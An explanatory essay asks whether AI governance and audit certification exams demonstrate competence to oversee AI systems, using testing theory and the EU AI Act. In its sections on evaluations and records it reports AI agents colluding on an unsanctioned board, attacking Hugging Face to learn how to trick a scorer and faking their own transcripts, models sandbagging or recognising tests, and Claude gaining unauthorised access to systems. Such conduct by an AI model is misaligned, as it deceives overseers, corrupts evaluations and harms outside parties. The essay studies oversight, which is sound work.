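# Can a certification exam show that someone is competent to oversee AI systems?

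## The exams on offer and what a pass is said to mean

Several professional associations now sell certification exams in the governance, audit, risk and security of artificial intelligence (AI). A typical candidate answers 90 or 100 multiple-choice questions, either at a test centre or at home, monitored by webcam. Those who pass and meet any other conditions the association sets may put initials after their names. The exams are aimed at people in law, compliance, risk management, IT audit and security, many of whom do some form of AI oversight, which means judging whether an AI system is safe and fit for use, monitoring it in use, and stepping in when it goes wrong. An employer who sees the initials may well assume that the holder can do that work. Whether the exam justifies that assumption depends in the first place on what it tests and on what the associations claim a pass shows.

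A licence is official permission that a person must have to practise an occupation such as surgery. Certification is a body's recognition that a person has met its requirements. It is usually voluntary, and people without it can generally do the same work. A certificate of course completion shows only that someone finished a course. Certifying bodies also call the document they issue a certificate, which can cause confusion, but the associations distinguish certifications from course certificates. ISACA, an international association for people who audit and secure information technology, lists "certificate programs" such as IT Audit Fundamentals separately from its certifications.

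Certifications in AI oversight exist, but there seems to be no general licence for it. A hospital may need a licensed doctor to take responsibility for a diagnostic system, but that licence is for medicine. A particular job can require a certification even where the law does not, and ISACA says that many organisations and government agencies require or recognise its credentials.

### The AIGP exam

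The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, 2024) launched the exam for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification on 5 March 2024. Candidates have two and three-quarter hours to answer 100 multiple-choice questions, with an optional 15-minute break halfway (IAPP, *Certification FAQs*). Of these questions, 85 count towards the score (IAPP, *The AIGP Candidate Handbook*, 2024). The other 15 are presumably new questions on trial. About 30% of the questions are tied to case studies about developing and using AI models.

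The sample questions in IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) give some idea of the exam's level. One asks whether an AI system is explainable when people can understand its input, output and functioning, when someone has disclosed these to people, or when people designed or documented them. Another asks for the primary purpose of an AI impact assessment. A third lists five things, including latency and data drift (a change over time in the data a model receives), and asks which three to track once a model is in production. A candidate who gets only two of the three right scores nothing on that question.

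To set the pass mark, IAPP first runs a trial version of the exam and analyses the results statistically. A board of experts then reviews the whole exam and each question, and decides how many correct answers a candidate should need. IAPP gives that number a score of 300 and scales the other scores around it, from 100 to 500, so a score of 300 does not mean that 60% of the answers were correct. In a hypothetical example in IAPP's general candidate handbook, 50 correct answers out of 75 earn a score of 300 (IAPP, 2025). The sections of the exam have no separate pass marks, so a candidate who is weak on monitoring deployed systems, for example, can make up the points on law.

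The AIGP has no prerequisites, so someone who has never worked on an AI system can take the exam. IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study but says the right amount varies with experience. It certifies candidates who pass once they have joined the association or paid a maintenance fee. IAPP's *Certification Candidate Appeal Form* (2022), which predates the AIGP exam by two years, describes IAPP certifications as resting "solely on exam results". Candidates who fail can buy another attempt and take it a week later.

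Under IAPP's 2024 rules, holders keep the certification by reporting 20 continuing education credits each two-year term and either paying USD 250 or staying a member. The 2026 study guide describes the 20-credit requirement as annual, which conflicts with the 2024 rules. An hour at an AI event earns one credit, and so do 40 pages of reading about AI, up to five credits a term. IAPP also allows up to seven credits a term for work such as AI audits, model testing and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points). But a holder can reach 20 credits without doing any of this work, and need not retake the exam unless IAPP has revoked the certification.

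### The AAIA exam

ISACA sells its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certification, introduced in 2025, to a narrower audience of people who already audit. In an AI audit, someone expected to be independent examines an AI system, or the organisation running it, against stated criteria. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions in 150 minutes, or 100 seconds a question, which is almost exactly the pace of the AIGP. Each question has four options and one best answer, and candidates may not bring notes, reference works or calculators.

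ISACA converts the number of correct answers to a scale from 200 to 800 and sets the pass mark at 450. As with the AIGP, some questions are on trial and do not count towards the score, and results for the separate subject areas are for information only. Candidates may take the exam four times within twelve months, but must wait 30 days after the first failure and 90 days after each later one.

The biggest difference is who may take the exam. When it was new, candidates needed an active credential as a Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA, ISACA's own), a Certified Internal Auditor or a US Certified Public Accountant. ISACA has since added accounting designations from Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, Nigeria and elsewhere. All CISA holders qualify, but holders of the other credentials must also have a role focused on IT audit or IT advice. AAIA holders therefore already had a qualification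 in audit or accounting, and some of what an employer values in them may come more from that qualification than from the 90 questions on AI.

After passing, candidates have five years to apply for the certification itself. They pay a USD 50 processing fee and agree to follow ISACA's code of ethics. The *Certification* entry in O*NET OnLine, a US occupational database, lists renewal as every three years, through continuing education and without re-examination.

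### Newer exams

ISACA has two more exams on the same pattern, each with 90 questions and for people who already hold a credential. Advanced in AI Security Management is for certified security managers. Advanced in AI Risk, which launched later, on 15 April 2026, is for IT risk professionals (Association Executives, *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk certification for IT risk professionals*). A certification in AI governance is meant to complete the series. It was in a trial phase in October 2026 and was due to launch in early 2027 (Maundrill, 2026, *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*).

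ISC2, the non-profit that runs the CISSP, the best-known general cybersecurity certification, announced a competing AI security exam on 26 October 2026. Poireault (2026), in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*, reports that 10,000 volunteers had already answered surveys about the tasks the job involves, and that ISC2 wanted 3,000 people to sit a pilot version in December. If the pilot goes well, the exam, which has no name yet, will open in the first quarter of 2027.

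Besides a pass, ISC2 will require four years of paid full-time work in cybersecurity or AI, including two years in cybersecurity and one year in at least two of the exam's subject areas. But an active CISSP, or one of several other ISC2 credentials, can satisfy the whole experience requirement, so a security professional could earn the new certification without having worked on AI.

### What the issuers claim for a pass

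Both IAPP and ISACA describe what a pass means in more than one way, and the descriptions differ in strength.

| Exam | Wider claim | Narrower statement |
|---|---|---|
| AIGP | IAPP: the holder "can ensure safety and trust" in the development and deployment of AI | IAPP: the credential shows "a fundamental understanding of AI governance" |
| AAIA | ISACA: the certification "validates expertise in conducting AI-focused audits" | ISACA: the passing score represents "the minimum standard of knowledge" |

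The AIGP study guide describes the certification in terms of both knowledge and ability. Near the front, IAPP refers to fundamental understanding and comprehension of best practices. Near the back, in a comparison of its four certifications, IAPP credits AIGP holders with "the ability to deploy AI" in ways that reduce risk and ensure safety and trust. Somebody may understand why a deployed model needs monitoring without ever having set up the monitoring or had to act on an alarm. "Ensure" is a stronger claim still because it promises a result, which depends on the system's developers, budget and deadline as well as on the overseer.

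Outsiders are more likely to see the wider claim. IAPP issues its certificates as digital badges, and it states on the badge site that the AIGP demonstrates that an individual can ensure safety and trust. The phrase about fundamental understanding is in a guide for candidates, which an employer checking a badge has little reason to open.

IAPP's 2024 handbook also describes the AIGP exam as "designed to determine professional competence and experience", although IAPP neither requires experience nor checks it. IAPP may assume that experienced people will find the questions easier. Even if they do, a candidate can also learn the answers from a book, so a pass does not show that the candidate has experience.

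ISACA's claims also vary in strength. In the exam outline, under the heading "Competencies tested and validated", ISACA says that the largest subject area "confirms your skill in assessing an organization's risk profile". In the candidate guide, it promises that certification "proves to employers that you have what it takes to add value". But the same guide says that the questions are meant to measure "practical knowledge and the application of general concepts and standards", which is a more modest claim and closer to what a four-option question could plausibly measure. ISACA has a better case than IAPP for the stronger claims because its candidates already hold an audit or accounting credential, but that case rests on the two qualifications together rather than on the AI exam alone.

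Some of what both associations say is ordinary sales copy, and IAPP does limit how holders may use the credential. Its code of conduct requires them to take on only work they can reasonably expect to complete with the necessary skill, knowledge and competence, and forbids them to represent a certification in a misleading way. This is sensible for an honest holder who knows their limits, but it leaves holders to judge their own competence, when an employer hoped to get that judgement from the exam.

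Part of the trouble is the verb "validate", which in everyday English means little more than "confirm". Testing specialists use "validity" for the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a test score. In that sense, an exam cannot validate anyone's expertise until someone has gathered evidence about the exam. ISC2's chief operating officer, Casey Marks, came closer to this usage in a statement that Poireault quotes, saying that the December pilot would supply evidence on "whether the examination measures AI security competence reliably, fairly and defensibly". A pilot can show a good deal about reliability, the degree to which a score or a pass would repeat on an equivalent test, but it cannot by itself show how the same people perform at work.

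### Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024

An employer who does not want to rely on an association's own claims can look for accreditation, which involves an outside organisation inspecting the certifying body. The international standard for bodies that certify people is ISO/IEC 17024. Its third edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), replaced the 2012 text in March 2026. In the United States, the main accreditor is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). It accredits more than 200 certifications under the standard and lists artificial intelligence among the fields it covers, according to ANAB's *Personnel Certification under ISO/IEC 17024*.

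Neither the AIGP nor the AAIA appears to hold this accreditation. IAPP says in its 2025 handbook that ANAB has not accredited the AIGP, but that the AIGP follows the same rigorous procedures as the certifications ANAB has accredited. Those are four privacy certifications, and they are still the only ones named in IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation*. A hurried reader could miss the AIGP's exclusion, because IAPP says in its answers to common questions that ANAB recognises its certifications, without mentioning an exception. The evidence for the AAIA is indirect. In its 2025 candidate guide, ISACA lists four of its older certifications as accredited, including CISA, but not the AAIA.

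The lack of accreditation does not prove that an exam is poor. Both exams are new, and accreditation requires test data. IAPP says its small Canadian and Asian privacy certifications lack the data to apply, and a similar shortage may have held back the AIGP, though IAPP does not give that reason. Newness is not a complete excuse, however, because ANAB has already accredited TRECCERT's certifications for people who implement and audit AI management systems under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

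According to TRECCERT, accreditation mainly verifies that the certifying body based its assessment on a proper job and practice analysis (a study of what practitioners actually do), develops and runs its exams securely and reliably, is impartial, and has rules for recertification. The standard also covers appeals, the competence of examiners, and the relation between certification and training. At IAPP, for example, trainers know which topics an exam will cover but are not allowed to see the questions, so candidates who pay for the course don't learn the questions in advance. The standard's 2026 edition adds requirements on how certifying bodies use AI.

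These checks are worthwhile, and an unaccredited body is asking the public to trust that it would pass them, but they cover only the body and its procedures. ISO/IEC define competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results", which is close to what an employer wants to know. They let each certification scheme decide whether its exam is written, oral, practical or observational, and monitoring people after certification is optional. A body could therefore seek accreditation for a multiple-choice exam in AI oversight without ever having a candidate work with an AI system.

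## What competence to oversee an AI system consists of

Competence here means the ability to apply knowledge, skills and judgement to the problems that arise in practice. This adds judgement to the knowledge and skills in the ISO/IEC definition. Overseers of AI systems also need judgement because they often face problems that no rule quite fits and have to decide which facts matter and how sure to be.

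Competence to oversee an AI system is easily confused with knowledge, performance on a given day and authority to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hospital with an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist there may know that such tools can get worse when the scans change. A competent radiologist could also notice that the tool has missed more bleeds since the hospital bought a new scanner, work out whether the scanner is the cause, and decide whether colleagues should stop relying on the tool in the meantime. Even a competent radiologist may miss a bleed at the end of a night shift, and a poor one may get lucky, so a single day's results are weak evidence of how competent someone is. A radiologist may also be right that the tool should be switched off but lack the authority to do it.

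Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this. An overseer can take over when the system fails, can spot its errors and decide whether to override them, or can work with it so that the two do better together than either does alone. Taking over mostly requires being able to do the underlying job, in this case reading scans. Spotting errors also requires a sense of how this particular tool goes wrong. Working well together requires leaving good outputs alone, since an overseer who overrides too much adds errors of their own.

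The skills also vary with the task. Oversight includes judging an evaluation, reading the records of what a system did and auditing a system in use, and these tasks have less in common than the single word suggests.

### Judging an evaluation

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Overseers are often reading a report on a test they didn't run, perhaps written by the company that built the system. They need to work out whether the test measured what the company says it measured, whether the system could have detected that it was being tested, and whether the conclusion follows from the results.

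In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* on the catastrophic risks from its models. One section covers misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend. The section's argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they keep hidden, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats.

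METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, assessed this section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they found much of the support for this too weak and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, so their conclusion may not hold for the next, more capable model.

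A model that fails a set of difficult tasks may be unable to do them, or it may have hidden abilities that the test missed. The testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or it may have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The score could be the same in all these cases, so a competent reader looks for some attempt to tell them apart, such as training the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps.

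It is even harder to tell whether a model recognised that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well in it and differently elsewhere, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Specialists disagree about this too. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. An overseer can't look up the right answer to a dispute like this, but a good one can say what further evidence would help to settle it and how uncertain to remain until then.

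Whether the conclusion follows depends partly on how the evidence combines. Anthropic gives four grounds for thinking that it has not overlooked severe, pervasive misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It describes the misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground, and as "very unlikely" overall. The stronger overall judgement is reasonable if the grounds would fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks would each miss a misaligned model one time in five. If the misses are independent, both checks miss it one time in 25. If both miss it for the same reason, for example because the model recognises tests, they miss it together one time in five and the second check adds nothing. The actual rate may well lie between these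 two figures, and a reviewer has to judge where.

METR uses similar questions in its other reviews. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the adequacy of the information separately from the rigour of the analysis, since a developer can reason badly from good data or carefully from too little. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in an earlier report about the risk of AI automating research and development, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

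### Spotting misaligned behaviour in records

AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, leave transcripts of their actions and often of their reasoning. An incident at OpenAI shows how much inference reading these transcripts can require. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what the agents had done and why (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

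The investigators first had to find out whether they had the right records. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample was useful for studying the attack but poor for estimating how many agents saw the message board and stayed out of it. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board, including some duplicates from the first set. To check how complete the collection was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

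The records might also have been false. Some agents had been researching ways to tamper with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The fakes that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators did not rule out that other agents had tampered without leaving a trace, but they thought it unlikely because they would have expected to see some partly successful attempts along the way, and they saw none.

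The investigators also had to work out the agents' motives. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. From the agents' messages and reasoning, the investigators inferred that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was a lesser aim. The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but as far as the investigators understood, OpenAI had not set up such a check. A reader of the records therefore had to separate what the agents believed from what was true. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined it anyway, which makes an innocent misunderstanding a poor explanation.

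The investigators used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of this reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text). The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third summarised a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running GPT-5.6 Sol, so Wijk and colleagues had to consider that the agents helping them might be lying. They saw no sign of it but were not confident they would have noticed.

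The investigators therefore had a second oversight job and had to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but people could not have read that much material in the time available.

Choosing which transcripts to search can matter as much as reading them well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic found a set of relevant transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and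 the company found no further cases as serious as the four.

The four cases are also difficult to interpret. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. An overseer would find it hard to tell whether Claude was misaligned or only misinformed without knowing whether it saw signs that its targets were real and, if so, what it did next.

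### Auditing a deployment

An auditor of the hospital's scan-reading tool would first settle the audit's criteria and scope, including whether it covers only the software or also how staff respond to its warnings. The auditor would then check whether the hospital is using the tool as its developer intended, with the same software version and similar scanners and patients.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists datasets, models, technical documentation, system logs and sometimes interviews with the people involved among the evidence that external auditors examine. Much of this evidence exists only if someone kept records long before the audit. The paper reports that documentation is often incomplete, partly because developers regard it as optional and time-consuming. An auditor who finds a gap has to decide whether it is a minor fault or rules out any conclusion.

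An overseer also needs to interpret accuracy figures carefully. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, and that the tool flags 19 of those and 98 of the others. It is then right about 901 scans, an accuracy of 90.1%. A tool that never flagged anything would be right about 980, an accuracy of 98%. An auditor who compared only these percentages would prefer the tool that misses every bleed. But the better tool raises about five false alarms for every real one, and busy staff may start to ignore it.

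An auditor must therefore also look at the people around the system. Gaube and colleagues describe at least three layers of oversight. In the hospital, a radiologist might correct individual reports as they come in, a developer might watch for a decline over many scans, and a compliance officer might require the developer to retrain the model. Even if each of them does their part properly, oversight could still fail, for instance if nobody tells the developer how often radiologists overrule the tool. The auditor has to find such gaps, report them without claiming more than the evidence supports, and ideally check later whether the hospital has closed them.

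Internal auditors work for the organisation whose system they examine. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, and that internal auditors rarely share the results outside the organisation. Verma and colleagues also credit external audits with producing objective reports, which seems too generous where the company under audit controls what the auditor may see or publish.

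### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes in some detail what people overseeing "high-risk" AI systems should be able to do. These systems include many of those used in healthcare, hiring and critical infrastructure. Article 14(4), reproduced in a guide for companies from Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025), requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Each depends partly on the overseer and partly on what others give them.

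| Ability in Article 14(4) | What the overseer needs | What others must supply |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A sense of how it normally behaves and how it fails | Documentation and monitoring data |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | The habit of checking plausible outputs | Enough time to check |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | An understanding of what a score or warning means | Suitable tools and explanations |
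| (d) Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Judgement about when it is wrong | Permission to disagree with it |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system safely | The ability to recognise when stopping is necessary | A working stop control and authority to use it |

The second ability, awareness of automation bias, is at best a start, because a person can be aware of the bias and still accept a wrong output.

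Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". *Recital 73*, part of the explanatory text before the articles, uses the same phrase. Since the Act lists the three separately, an employer cannot safely assume that someone who attended a course is competent, or that a competent person has the authority to stop the system. For certain biometric identification systems, Article 14(5) generally requires that two people with all three confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

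Article 4 is about AI literacy and covers many more people. In the 2024 text, providers and deployers must take measures to give their staff sufficient AI literacy, taking account of their knowledge, experience and the setting in which they use AI. A general course may help meet this requirement, but it would not show that a particular person can oversee a particular high-risk system.

All of this wording dates from 2024, and amendments followed in 2026 under a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission had proposed the package partly to postpone the duties for high-risk systems and to replace companies' duty under Article 4 with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. An employer therefore needs to check the amended text and dates.

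None of these articles, in the 2024 text, mentions a certificate. In a guide that is not legally binding, AESIA recommends assessing whether people have absorbed their training. It also suggests building a "forced error" mode into the system to test users' judgement and how far they trust the system. An outside exam might contribute to the assessment, but it could hardly replace the forced errors, which have to occur in the system the person will oversee.

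### What belongs to the person and what belongs to the job

An overseer needs access to the system and its records, time, independence from the people under scrutiny, and the power to stop the system, all of which come with the job rather than from personal qualities. Gaube and colleagues similarly separate human factors, such as knowledge, skill and motivation, from technical and organisational ones. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

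If a hospital refuses to let an experienced auditor see the tool's logs, the auditor is as competent as before but can no longer do the job. In a METR review that comes close to this case, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's written report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review, though it removed nothing. Sixteen days later METR reviewed another section, on AI automating research and development, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). These reviewers had extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. They agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so the comparison is imperfect, but it would be strange to attribute the difference in evidence to the reviewers'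 skill.

More access to evidence did not remove the need for judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the non-public evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, so readers of the assessment have to take more on trust than METR did.

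Anthropic has since given METR more access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that in October six METR staff began receiving nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. In September, after Anthropic announced its plan to embed outside evaluators, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a real check on the company because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also praises METR's professionalism and candour. The objection is almost entirely to METR's position, so a more skilled reviewer in the same position would face it too.

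However, the overseer's own qualities and the conditions of the job are not entirely separate. Wijk and colleagues got better records from OpenAI partly because they noticed what was missing and said so, which a weaker team might not have done. Independence also depends partly on character. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though they did accept free use of its models, and they admit that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting decisions. Admitting this took some candour, but it doesn't remove the pressure. A competent overseer who lacks access can at least refuse to reassure people. Jurkovic and colleagues did something like this when they said they were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

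A team can be competent to oversee an AI system even if no member has every skill required. In the hospital, the radiologist can recognise a missed bleed but not a fault in the model, the engineer can find the fault but cannot read a scan, and the compliance officer can do neither but knows when the hospital must report a problem. None of them could oversee the tool alone, but together they may do it well.

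But their separate skills are not enough. Suppose the tool starts missing bleeds on scans from the new scanner, which produces a tenth of all scans. The radiologist sees two misses in a month and puts them down to bad luck. The engineer sees that overall accuracy has hardly moved. Neither has a reason to call the other. To catch the problem, the radiologist needs to know enough about AI to suspect a pattern, the engineer needs to know that scanners differ, and the hospital needs to give them an occasion to discuss what they see. Each member's competence therefore includes some shared knowledge and the ability to recognise when a question is for someone else to answer. An exam could reasonably test part of that shared knowledge.

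IAPP's research supports the idea that the work should be done by teams. In *AI Governance Skills Framework*, published by IAPP in September 2026, Casovan and her colleagues divide AI governance into eight types of work: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. They conclude that no single role covers all of it, based on IAPP's surveys from 2023 to 2026, other organisations' research, and job profiles collected between January and July 2026. Job profiles show what employers ask for, which may differ from what prevents harm, but they are good evidence of how widely the work is spread. IAPP hopes to match the roles to training or to a European competence standard in a later version, but says the market must mature first.

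## The argument from a pass to competence

An employer who takes the initials after someone's name as proof of competence is relying on an argument that is seldom written down. It goes from a score on one afternoon to a judgement about how the person will handle AI systems they have not yet seen. Michael Kane, a testing specialist who directed research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes much of the US exam for lawyers, developed a way to check such arguments. The method is to write out every inference between the score and the conclusion, then ask what supports each one and what counts against it. Kane explained it in a 2005 article for The Bar Examiner, *The Role of Licensure Tests*.

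Kane argues in *Practice-Based Standard Setting* that validation should be a search for faults, and quotes the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who thought the purpose of validation was "to find out what might be wrong" with an interpretation of a score. An exam deserves some trust if serious attempts to find fault with it have failed.

### Four premises

The current version of Kane's method has four steps. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) uses them as its guide to professional exams in general. For an exam in AI oversight, the argument runs as follows.

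1. **Scoring.** The score correctly records how well the candidate answered these questions without help.
2. **Generalisation.** A candidate who did well on these questions would do well on any other set that the exam could have contained.
3. **Extrapolation.** A candidate who would do well on all such questions would also do well at overseeing AI systems at work.
4. **Decision.** A candidate who reaches the pass mark is good enough for the job the employer has in mind.

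If all four are true, someone who passed is competent to oversee AI systems. The argument fails if any of them is false, however good the evidence for the others. Testing organisations put most of their effort into the first two. Margolis and colleagues say that evidence for these is much easier to produce.

For a multiple-choice exam, the safest premise is that answers are scored correctly, because a computer applies the same key to everyone. The premise fails if the key is wrong, and there is some risk of this for questions on AI law when legislators amend the law between editions of the exam. IAPP's *Certification Candidate Handbook 2025* allows candidates to appeal against a question they think is inaccurate, but IAPP does not let them see the questions again, so they have to remember what was wrong.

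The scoring premise also fails if a candidate gets outside help. IAPP warns candidates against websites that sell stolen questions, and it calls testing at home "inherently less-secure" than testing at a centre. Language models can now provide this help too. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (Witherspoon, Aye and Hao, 2025) reports how ten of them scored on IAPP's AIGP practice exam without reference materials. The best answered 93.9% of the questions correctly and the worst 72.7%. Nine of the ten scored above 83.3%, which the paper treats as a certain pass. That threshold is an estimate, since IAPP does not publish the number of correct answers needed, and the practice questions are not the real ones. Still, these models are now old, and a candidate who could use a current model without being caught on the webcam would very probably pass. How often this happens is unknown.

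The generalisation premise is about luck in the choice of questions. An AIGP score is based on 85 questions, out of thousands of possible questions about AI governance, and a candidate may happen to know the topics that come up. Reliability measures how little this luck affects scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. For exams with serious consequences, Kane, in The Bar Examiner in 2009, expected a reliability above 0.8 and preferably above 0.9. The 200 multiple-choice questions in most US bar exams have a reliability of about 0.9, while a written paper of six to ten essays and practical tasks has a reliability of about 0.7.

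Reliability rises with the number of questions. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the usual way to estimate this effect, an exam with 85 questions as good as the bar exam's would have a reliability of about 0.79, just below Kane's lower limit. This is only a rough estimate for the AIGP, because its questions may be better or worse than the bar exam's. IAPP's handbook gives neither a reliability figure nor a pass rate.

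Whether the same people would pass an equivalent exam matters more to an employer than whether it would rank all the candidates in the same order. Somebody far above the pass mark would pass almost any version, but somebody close to it might pass one version and fail another. This gives exam bodies a reason not to set a separate pass mark for each section. If candidates must pass all four sections of an exam, a good candidate with a 90% chance of passing each one, independently of the rest, has only a 66% chance of passing the exam. Kane therefore recommends a single total, in which strong answers in one area make up for weak ones in another. IAPP and ISACA both use a single total, so someone who knows little about monitoring can still pass.

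High reliability does not help if the exam measures the wrong thing. Kane compares this to a stopped watch, which is perfectly consistent but right only twice a day. Whether an AI oversight exam measures the right thing depends on the extrapolation premise, which would be false if people could do well on the questions but badly at the work. *Establishing the Validity of Licensing Examination Scores* (Boulet, 2019) lists several things that can raise or lower a score without affecting how well someone does the work, including time pressure, guessing and test-taking skill. AIGP candidates have less than two minutes per question and cannot consult anything. The outside investigators of OpenAI's agents had six days and could look up anything, but they were not given four explanations to choose from. Margolis and colleagues point out that doctors who pick the right action on a test may not take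 it at work, and the same may be true of people who oversee AI systems.

The language models' passing scores show that answering the exam questions doesn't require work experience. They don't prove that a person's competence can't be inferred from a pass. A model can absorb the text of a law without ever having done the job, whereas many people who know the law learned it while doing related work. Knowledge and skill could therefore go together in people even if they don't in machines. Witherspoon and colleagues say that the exams do not cover all the work and judgement that the profession requires.

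The decision premise depends on the pass mark. Setting the mark means deciding how good is good enough, which Kane treats as a matter of judgement that studies can inform but not settle. A mark can be too low, or it can suit one job and not another. IAPP's experts may have chosen a sensible minimum for somebody who drafts a company's AI policy, but the same minimum could be nearly irrelevant to somebody who must decide when to switch off a hospital's scan-reading tool. A false pass, which is a pass for someone who lacks the competence that others take it to show, also does more harm in some jobs than in others. An employer should want a stricter test where a false pass could lead to deaths than where it would cause a week's delay, but an exam with one pass mark cannot suit both cases.

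Kane advises exam bodies to keep their claims modest, because each extra claim adds an inference that needs evidence. IAPP's claim that an AIGP holder has a fundamental understanding of AI governance depends mostly on the first two premises and a sensible pass mark. Its other claim, that the holder can ensure safety and trust, requires all four premises and more.

### Three ways to justify a professional exam

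Kane considers three models of assessment and concludes that the first, watching candidates work, is impractical for broad professions. In this model, the examiner observes a sample of real work and infers how the candidate will perform in general. This requires little extrapolation, since the test is the work, but it weakens scoring and generalisation. Real cases differ, experts disagree about the best course, and an examiner who can see the candidate may be swayed by age, accent or appearance. Candidates' performance also varies a great deal from task to task, even when the tasks are similar.

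Direct observation can be very unreliable, as a medical example that Kane takes from Hubbard's 1971 work shows. The US National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to develop a reliable bedside assessment of medical students. When one observer rated a student with one patient and another rated the same student with a different patient, their ratings agreed no more often than expected by chance. The remedy is to observe many tasks with many examiners, which is expensive. Kane allows that direct observation can work for narrow jobs, such as operating one kind of equipment. Monitoring a single scan-reading tool may be narrow enough, but AI governance as a whole is too broad.

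In the second model, the score is a prediction. Employers' selection tests work this way, and so does the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, whose makers can check scores against first-year grades. The questions can take any form as long as the scores predict the criterion, which is the measure of real performance used to check them. A whole profession seldom has a good criterion. Income and awards are easy to count but poor measures of how well a lawyer serves clients, and ratings by colleagues depend on who does the rating. Susan Case, then director of testing at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, adds in The Bar Examiner's testing column of November 2009 that a disappointing result would be hard to interpret. If many newly licensed lawyers performed badly, the pass mark might be at fault rather than the questions. Some lawyers with ample knowledge also fail their clients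 because they are drunk, dishonest or disorganised.

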